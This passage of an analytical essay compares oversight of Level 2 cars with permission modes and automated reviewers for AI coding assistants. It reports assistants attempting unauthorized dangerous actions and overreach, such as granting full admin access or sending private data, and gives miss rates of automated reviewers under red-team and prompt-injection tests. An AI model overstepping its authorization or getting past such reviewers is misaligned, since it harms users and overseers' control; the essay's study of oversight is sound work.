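| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lane changes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
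| Cruise control resuming | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Lexus's Teammate was the only system rated acceptable overall. General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, David Harkey pointed out that at least one system performed well in each category, so the fixes already exist. The cars were from model years 2021 to 2024, and the two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall, so some systems may do better now.

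In these ratings, Ford's BlueCruise on the Mustang Mach-E was one of two systems with acceptable driver monitoring, the best mark any system got in that category. Its attention reminders were rated good, and its only poor mark was for safety features. Yet the camera in the San Antonio car, also a Mach-E, classified its driver as attentive up to the crash. Even a car that met every requirement for eyes and hands would not address the problem Victor and colleagues found, because some of their drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel.

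### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In a similar test, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

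The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

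If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, so a command that got past one was more likely than average to get past the other. Counting a command as detected if either refused it would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person who checks this way adds very little to auto mode.

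Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Either habituation or growing trust would produce such a decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the vendor didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

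Even early in a session, though, testers approved most of the dangerous commands. If they had kept refusing commands at that early rate, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143. On that estimate, the later decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers had little reason to read the prompts, because the code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. In the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, their *L* was close to zero, so even a quick check took more effort than it was worth. A developer working on her own project has something to lose. Knowing what she asked for and which files matter should also help her recognize a command that doesn't belong.

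Other features of the test, however, made participants more likely to catch a bad command than they would be in ordinary work. People are often more careful when they know that someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the request to clean up old branches led to a deletion that looked like part of the job.

Including only one dangerous command per session made the test more realistic, because such commands are rare in ordinary work. If every third prompt had been dangerous, the testers would soon have learned to look for dangerous ones, and the result would have been weak evidence about ordinary work.

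Like the crash rate on the test track, the 13.6% figure doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. Some testers presumably approved the command without reading it, while others read it and didn't see the danger. If people who read a prompt catch half of the dangerous commands, about 27% of the testers were reading. If they catch 90%, only about 15% were. Clearer wording would help people who read the prompt and misunderstood it, but not those who approved it without reading. The time each tester spent on the prompt might have helped separate the two groups, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

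Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside vendor, which made the result somewhat more independent. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode rejected during the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Developers would match auto mode's 89% only if they caught six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. A careful developer guarding a live database might do that. The average user seems unlikely to, after months of prompts that were nearly all harmless. The test didn't measure either kind of user.

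### How the automated reviewer performs on real mistakes

Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode did measure false alarms. The reviewer first uses a fast filter that answers only yes or no and errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this process on 10,000 actions from its staff's real sessions and on 52 real cases in which the assistant had attempted a dangerous action the user hadn't authorized.

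| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block about 840 harmless actions and miss about 7 dangerous ones. With both stages, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. Anthropic in effect accepted about ten more misses to avoid about 800 false alarms.

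With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user has an advantage over the reviewer because she knows what she meant. The paid testers in the experiment had little chance to use that advantage, since they were working on somebody else's project and the commands were dangerous whatever anyone had meant.

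The reviewer can also catch problems that a busy person would probably miss. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the assistant to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. To spot the problem from the prompt, a developer would have had to know what the role allowed. Auto mode detected that the role went far beyond the request.

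Anthropic has since tried to strengthen the reviewer. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12% of artificial attacks before Anthropic's changes and 7% after. Apollo built the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of how much it misses in ordinary work.

Anthropic also cites the company Gusto, where about 10% of recent sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode works, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

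### Why the flagged sessions don't settle it

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favors auto mode. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those under manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

However, nobody assigned these users to a mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. If users follow that advice, more of the sessions that could damage a live system will be manual. Suppose a fifth of flagged sessions involving live systems end in serious harm in either mode. If about 32% of the manual sessions and 12% of the auto mode sessions involved live systems, the reported gap would appear even if auto mode prevented no harm.

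A session in Manual mode can also include commands that nobody saw, because allow rules let some run without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions ran because a person approved them at a prompt, so some of the 6.3% may reflect overly broad rules rather than careless approvals.

The figures would be more informative if the safety system flagged the assistant's attempts, whether or not they succeeded. A lower share of sessions with harm would then partly measure what auto mode had blocked. To remove the effect of users' choices, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to the two modes at random.

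### People who wrote their own rules

People might decide better before a task than in the middle of it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that took the same 18 actions over a day while handling email and a trip. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

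One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by writing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Decide on flagged actions | Write own rules |
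|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with flagged actions, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

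The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Seventeen of the 35 participants approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

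The approval rates in the table are not a fair comparison, because the rule-writing group's figure leaves out people who chose "never" for an action and so saw no prompt for it. The share of overreach blocked does include them, and the rule-writing group's share was still the lowest of the three. Yan's experiment can't show why, but having written rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. In all three groups, participants reported a high degree of control.

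Approving overreach is not always a mistake, since a user may welcome a $12 travel insurance policy they hadn't requested. Among those who reviewed every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying they were traveling. They also allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so they were telling the actions apart.

The second group's results don't measure how well an automated reviewer works alone, because a person made the final decision on every action the model flagged. If the model had blocked the ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

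### Better prompts, fewer prompts or a machine reviewer

Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions when they saw every action, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of clearly dangerous commands. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but two differences suggest how to improve prompts. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and more than a third of the actions warranted closer scrutiny. To test the effect of wording, researchers could show half of a group of developers a dangerous command as code and the other half the same command with a plain account of what it would destroy.

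Reducing the number of prompts may help less than people expect. The testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. In Yan's second group, the model cut the prompts from 18 to 10 but kept all the overreach. Participants in that group blocked slightly less of the overreach than those who saw all 18, though the difference could be due to chance.

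Those prompts gave the same description as the others, however. A developer might read more carefully if she knew that a prompt appeared only when something was probably wrong. In the example with 100 dangerous actions in 10,000, about one in ten of the actions that Anthropic's fast filter flags would be dangerous, as would about two in three of those that both stages would block. Both rates are far above the 0.28% at which reading a prompt became worthwhile for the developer in the earlier example. She would have good reason to read, and she could use her knowledge of what she had meant to judge the flagged actions. She still couldn't catch the dangerous actions that the reviewer failed to flag.

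Drivers often have no time to consult anyone. Victor and colleagues concluded that the automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act. Their training course was meant to make this clear, but 16 of the 60 people who took it still crashed. When a car approaches a stopped vehicle at highway speed, the equivalent of an automated reviewer is emergency braking that works at that speed. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current sensors to provide it.

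In Anthropic's test, a machine reviewer for coding assistants reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116, almost eightfold. People may respond by giving the assistant more to do. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, and some companies leave the assistant running overnight. But the assistant would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the reduction. A much smaller increase would cancel it for someone who used to check carefully. If she caught half of the dangerous actions herself and the reviewer misses 17%, three times as many attempts would be enough. If she caught 90%, switching to auto mode would let more dangerous actions through even with no increase in attempts, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

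Under that advice, a user in auto mode has the new task of noticing when the assistant has moved on to something high-stakes, usually without a prompt to alert her. The driver of a Level 2 car similarly has to judge whether conditions are still within the system's limits.

The user also has to take over when the reviewer has blocked so many actions that the prompts return. By then she may not have followed the work for an hour, and the assistant keeps trying actions that the reviewer blocks. Bainbridge's operators faced the same difficulty when they had to take over a plant they had not been watching. The experiment with paid testers doesn't cover this situation, because the testers had seen every prompt up to the dangerous one.

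One developer's inattention doesn't make a colleague more likely to miss a dangerous command, but a shared automated reviewer that misjudges a certain kind of request may do so for every user who makes it. A long record of good decisions on other requests wouldn't reveal the problem. A company could look for such errors by regularly planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as the vendor did, and recording whether the reviewer blocks them and whether anyone notices when it doesn't.

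## Whether levels and modes are stable categories

People use labels such as "Level 2" and "auto mode" to decide who has to check a system's work and to predict whether anyone will. A label that works well for assigning this responsibility can be nearly useless for predicting whether anyone checks.

The labels on cars and coding assistants also describe different things, though neither covers what the person does. An SAE level describes the duty that a design leaves to the driver, whether or not the car enforces it. Permission modes describe the software's behavior. In Manual mode, for example, the assistant shows a prompt and waits.

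### Why misuse does not change a level

SAE International says no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level, because the level reflects what the maker intended. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even after it encounters a road it can't handle. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, in SAE International's words, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

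Fixing the roles in advance is coherent, because otherwise a driver could escape the duty to supervise by neglecting it. If levels followed behavior, a Level 2 car whose driver fell asleep would count as Level 3 or 4, since only the system would be watching the road, and the driver would count as something closer to a passenger.

A drawback of the SAE levels is that they describe every trip in a Level 2 car the same way, whether the driver watched the road or slept. SAE International acknowledged this in its 2017 slides, writing that the categories reflect the driver's role "in proper usage".

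The scheme assigns the job of watching fairly clearly. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes it as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". But the standard assigns technical roles and leaves legal responsibility to others. The maker also picks the level, and an outsider can't prove by testing that the maker picked wrongly. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) describes a "Level 2 loophole", in which companies test autonomous vehicles on public roads under a label that attracts little oversight. The NTSB points out that the US Transportation Department's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5.

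### Testing a label as a prediction

Suppose researchers could score every session by the share of time in which the user was really supervising. The variation in those scores would have two parts:

total variance = variance between labels + variance within labels

The label predicts supervision better when differences between modes make up a larger share of the total variance in supervised time. Suppose supervised time averages 70% in one mode and 50% in another, people use both modes equally, and the standard deviation among users of each mode is 20 points. The mode then explains 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%, of the variance. If you picked one user of each mode at random, the user of the less supervised mode would supervise more about one time in four.

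The camera trials and usage logs give some idea of whether supervision under one label stays similar when the product, the user, the user's experience or the software changes, but they don't measure both parts.

### One label on different products

A single Ford Mustang Mach-E has two rather different Level 2 systems. One requires hands on the wheel and works on most roads with suitable lane markings. The other, hands-free BlueCruise, works on fewer roads. According to the NTSB, the hands-on system runs at up to 113 mph and BlueCruise at up to 80 mph. Both are Level 2 because the driver must still watch the road.

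The spread is wider across manufacturers. In the IIHS survey, Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to be comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The NTSB also found that IIHS and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organization, had reached different assessments of these systems in some of the same vehicles. None of this evidence directly compares how closely people watch the road in different Level 2 cars. The Utah trial used five models but had only 30 drivers, an average of six per model, which is too few for that comparison. Still, a fourfold difference in people's comfort probably affects their attention.

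Coding assistants have no equivalent of the SAE standard, and each company names its own modes. Codex and Claude Code could both truthfully advertise that "the user approves risky actions", even though Codex's sandbox eliminates most of the approval prompts that Claude Code shows in Manual mode.

The modes that need less from the user look more alike. Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review and Cursor's Auto-review all have a model review actions in the user's place. Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's Full Access and Cursor's Run Everything have no such review. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor added a GitHub Copilot permission level called Autopilot, which approves every action and also answers the assistant's own questions.

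Modes described as doing the same job can carry different risks. In tests for Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. In each attack, the assistant came across content while working that was meant to trick it into doing something harmful, such as sending out private data.

| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
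| Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Claude Code with no reviewer resisted these attacks better than Codex with one, so the choice of product made more difference than the choice of mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the shared browser tools lacked safeguards that both companies build into their own. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Even so, a developer who had learned from one product how much checking a mode needs could be badly wrong about the other, because the amount of checking worth doing depends on the error rate, which developers can't tell from a mode's name.

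### Different users, and the same user later

Among the Utah drivers who got warnings, the rate of warnings varied more than fiftyfold, even though their systems shared the same label. Developers also varied in how much autonomy they granted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the standard deviation between developers was about 3.6 times the standard deviation between activities. However, the survey compared activities rather than permission modes, so it doesn't show that the mode matters little.

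People's behavior changes with experience in both domains, and permission modes reflect some of the resulting disengagement, while SAE levels do not. Drivers in the Tesla trial and in two of the three Volvo groups became more distracted over a month, but their cars were Level 2 throughout. When a developer gets tired of approving commands and turns on auto-approve, her mode changes too. The software records that switch, so Anthropic could report that full auto-approve becomes more common with experience.

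But a user's settings can also change how much supervision a mode provides. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every `python` command, but according to Anthropic, the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Suppose a developer with such a rule switches from auto mode to Manual because she is about to work on something delicate. Her Python commands, which a reviewer would have judged in auto mode, now run with no check at all, so Manual gives them less supervision even though its name suggests more.

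### After an update or a new default

The definition of Level 2 never required hands on the wheel, although the term originally suggested it. General Motors' Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, and Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021, allowed hands-free driving without any change to the definition. Software updates within one product may matter as much. The Volvo drivers with the newest software were the only group heavily distracted from the start. They also differed from the drivers in the other groups, so the updates may not be the reason, but no one could have predicted a change from the level alone.

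Tesla's Full Self-Driving has changed more than any of these. In 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name. That year the system also began to monitor drivers mainly through the cabin camera when it could see their eyes, instead of requiring regular force on the wheel. In late 2025 Elon Musk approved some texting. The car now handles whole trips with turns and traffic lights, and drivers get fewer physical reminders to supervise. The system is still Level 2 because Tesla expects the driver to watch.

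Level 3 would remove the driver's duty to supervise, but it has spread slowly. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada, where it worked only on some highways and up to about 40 mph. The company left it out of the updated S-Class in early 2026 and promoted a more capable Level 2 system instead. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer an eyes-off system in 2028. A manufacturer can currently sell more automation at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 driver has to cover for whatever the system can't do.

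Claude Code's auto mode went from an option to the default in about five months. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 for people who were already skipping the approval prompts, and said it was "arguably a regression" for anyone carefully approving every action. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with what an average user approves, and found that it did better. Both judgments can be right, but a mode designed for people who had stopped checking is now the default for careful users too.

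Users could choose a different default, and company administrators could set one for everyone or turn auto mode off. In late October, Anthropic began extending the new default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The reviewer changed as well. It is now designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests happened because the reviewer wrongly treated the user as having consented. With a flat prohibition, the reviewer no longer has to judge consent for this class of actions. "Auto mode" in August therefore meant a stricter check than in March, applied to a broader group of users.

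The change of default also alters what can be inferred from a person's use of Manual mode. Suppose that in March 20% of Manual users read their prompts carefully, and that after August all of them keep Manual mode but only a quarter of the others do. Careful readers would then make up half of Manual users, although nobody had become more careful. A study comparing approvals in Manual mode before and after August could easily mistake this for an improvement in how carefully people read prompts.

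### What names suggest

Most drivers know their car's system by its brand name rather than its SAE level. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 people about five Level 2 systems, giving only the names. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot" on, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five that permitted hands-free driving. 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others. Many respondents had never used such a car, so the survey measures first impressions of a name rather than what owners do after a year.

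NHTSA made the same criticism when it closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024. It wrote that the name "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", whereas other makers mostly used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". SAE International advises against the term "self-driving", but the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" includes it, along with a qualifier that contradicts it.

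Claude Code provides a counterexample. The option that turns on bypass mode is explicitly named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, yet a quarter of interactive sessions start with it. Some of those sessions run in isolated containers, and a milder name might have attracted even more people. But a frightening name evidently doesn't stop people who find the prompts tiresome. Names probably matter most to people who don't yet know the product.

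### What the courts and California decided

California's Department of Motor Vehicles pursued Tesla for several years over the names of its driver-assistance features. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers, and gave the company time to comply before a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars. In February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the license, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding. The case concerned advertising, so the department did not have to show that the names had caused anyone to stop watching the road.

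*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S on Autopilot was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he had been careless. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

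Under the SAE scheme, the driver in Key Largo was solely responsible for watching the road. The jury could accept that and still find against Tesla, because a maker can be liable for a design or sales message that made the driver's failure more likely. Before the verdict, Robertson (2024) argued in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that automakers were probably wrong to hold the driver fully responsible, since they had worked hard to win the public's trust in these features. The verdict shows that "Level 2" is not a complete defense, though one verdict does not settle the law, particularly while an appeal is possible.

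Tesla had also relied on the driver's duty to pay attention after the 2018 Mountain View crash. *Unsafe At Any Level*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a Tesla statement that the crash could only have happened if the driver, Walter Huang, was not paying attention. Huang probably wasn't paying attention, but the car had also steered itself into the barrier.

### SAE's defense and its critics

SAE International responds that critics fault its standard, J3016, for not doing things it was never meant to do. The standard is meant to be descriptive, without imposing requirements or covering whether a feature is safe. A complete description of a feature needs both its level and its operational design domain. SAE International calls the two together a usage specification. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, the standard was described as a sort of "Constitution"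 for definitions, with other documents supplying the detail. A retrospective from SAE, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), adds that the standard began with technical terms and later expanded to recognize the human roles.

This defense is mostly sound for the definitions but weaker for the level numbers. SAE International states that the levels are names rather than ranks and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. But in the same document, when explaining how it adapted an earlier German scheme, SAE says its categories have "a step-wise progression through the levels". Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* argues that car companies liked the idea of a progression because it implied that their existing driver assistance work would lead to self-driving cars. According to the article, however, the first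 automated vehicle to reach the market was a slow shuttle with no driver controls, which would count as Level 4.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a car that does only what its level's definition requires is unlikely to be safe. The definition of Level 2 doesn't require the car to monitor the driver or to refuse to work on unsuitable roads. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he adds that consumers need a scheme they can grasp from a single picture, which the levels can't provide.

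Koopman's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes keeping the existing levels and adding a "Level 2+" for any Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or take a highway ramp. Level 2+ would be regulated together with Level 3. He reasons that nobody can watch a nearly perfect system closely for hours, so the car should keep everyone safe until the driver is ready to take over, which might take 10 or 30 seconds. SAE International forbids such in-between levels because they blur the division of roles. This follows from its own logic, since the driver of a Level 2+ car has the same role as any other Level 2 driver. Koopman instead wants to group systems by how people are likely to behave with them.

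Such a category would need evidence about behavior, and the evidence so far is mixed. Interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that drivers may have been more attentive with early Full Self-Driving than with the simpler Autopilot, because it was less dependable. Koopman's argument applies better to systems that seldom fail, which presumably include newer versions. But if the category predicts inattention only once the software is good enough, it would have to take account of the software's error rate as well as whether it can make turns.

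### Classifying by who should answer for a mistake

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have also proposed replacing the levels for legal purposes with four modes: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing (*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, 2023). In conventional mode a person drives, in supervisory mode a person oversees the computer, and in autonomous mode the computer is responsible for driving safely. Testing is a separate mode because a trained safety driver in an unfinished vehicle has a different job from a customer in a finished one.

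The scheme then specifies when responsibility passes from the computer to the person. Koopman (2023) proposes in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the computer should meet the standard of a reasonable human driver, and that the manufacturer should be responsible for the computer's negligence. A person in supervisory mode is at fault if they fail to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to have known to. The car also needs effective driver monitoring. These rules are meant to stop the driver from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a machine's failure.

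In San Antonio, one rule would count against the driver and the other against Ford. A stopped car ahead is an obvious reason to brake, so the driver should have intervened, but the monitoring had rated him attentive while he looked at a screen. A court would still have to weigh the two, but it would at least be considering what happened on that trip. Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, offer definitions that a legislature could adopt.

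Widen and Koopman (2023) also doubt that Level 3 settles responsibility as clearly as its definition suggests. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* considers a car that runs a red light and kills someone without having asked the user to take over. The user was allowed not to watch the road, and criminal law has no ready way to treat the computer as the driver.

Feng and colleagues proposed five user roles for AI agents in 2025, which participants in the pilot by Wu and colleagues found hard to interpret. The roles run from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who only monitors. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. This distinction is useful because a very capable assistant can still be designed to stop at every command.

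Under this scheme, a developer in Manual mode is an approver and one in auto mode is close to an observer. But a developer who presses Yes without reading is an approver only in name, just as a sleeping Level 2 driver is a driver only in name. Classifying the person instead of the machine doesn't solve this problem as long as the designer assigns the roles. Researchers could assign them from recorded behavior, but the roles would then describe sessions rather than developers, because the same developer could fill several in a day.

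### Making the design enforce the label

Safety agencies have instead tried to make the car do more to keep the driver in the role its level assumes. In 2020, the NTSB asked SAE International to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring. In 2026, having received no response, it closed the request as unacceptable and recommended that NHTSA require effective monitoring in every new Level 2 car. It also asked the Transportation Department for guidelines on designs that keep drivers involved, such as steering a driver can share with the system.

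The European Union is further along, having required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The warnings must work both in manual driving and with the automation on, so the requirement doesn't depend on the car's level. To get a top rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program, a car must warn the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, or after a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a forward look of at least 2 seconds resets the count. The driver in San Antonio looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so under Euro NCAP's criteria he would probably have had more and earlier warnings than Ford's timer gave him.

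If such rules worked perfectly, no car could stay in Level 2 without supervision, so "Level 2" would predict supervision. They can't work perfectly, because a camera measures where the eyes point, and some drivers on the Swedish test track hit the obstacle while looking ahead. Koopman also doubts that monitoring can ensure quick reactions after hours of monotony. A company that turns off auto mode for all its developers faces the same limit, because it can't make them read the prompts that appear.

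### The comparison with speed limits

People ignoring Level 2's rules is not a good reason to abolish the category, just as constant speeding doesn't make a 55 mph limit meaningless. Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road, so a driver who is texting has clearly broken that rule. But the level doesn't show whether drivers comply. A regulator who assumes that somebody is watching the road because the car is Level 2 makes the same mistake as an engineer who designs a crosswalk by assuming that traffic obeys the speed limit instead of measuring how fast it goes.

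The comparison with speeding also makes Level 2 look better than it should. A speeding driver can read his speed on the dashboard and comply by lifting his foot. The driver in San Antonio told Ford that he had been paying attention, so he may not have known that he was breaking the rule. And if Bainbridge was right that people can't monitor a quiet system for more than half an hour, drivers can't comply with the duty to watch for longer than that. How much this excuses them depends on how many lose attention without meaning to and how many choose to pick up the phone, and the recordings rarely show which.

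Permission prompts fit the comparison with speed limits better, because a developer can always comply. The prompt waits for her, and reading it takes only time. When most drivers exceed a speed limit, traffic engineers sometimes raise it, often to about the speed that 85% of drivers stay under. This puts more drivers within the law without slowing any of them down. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, when it concluded that many users were not reading their permission prompts and stopped requiring most of them by default.
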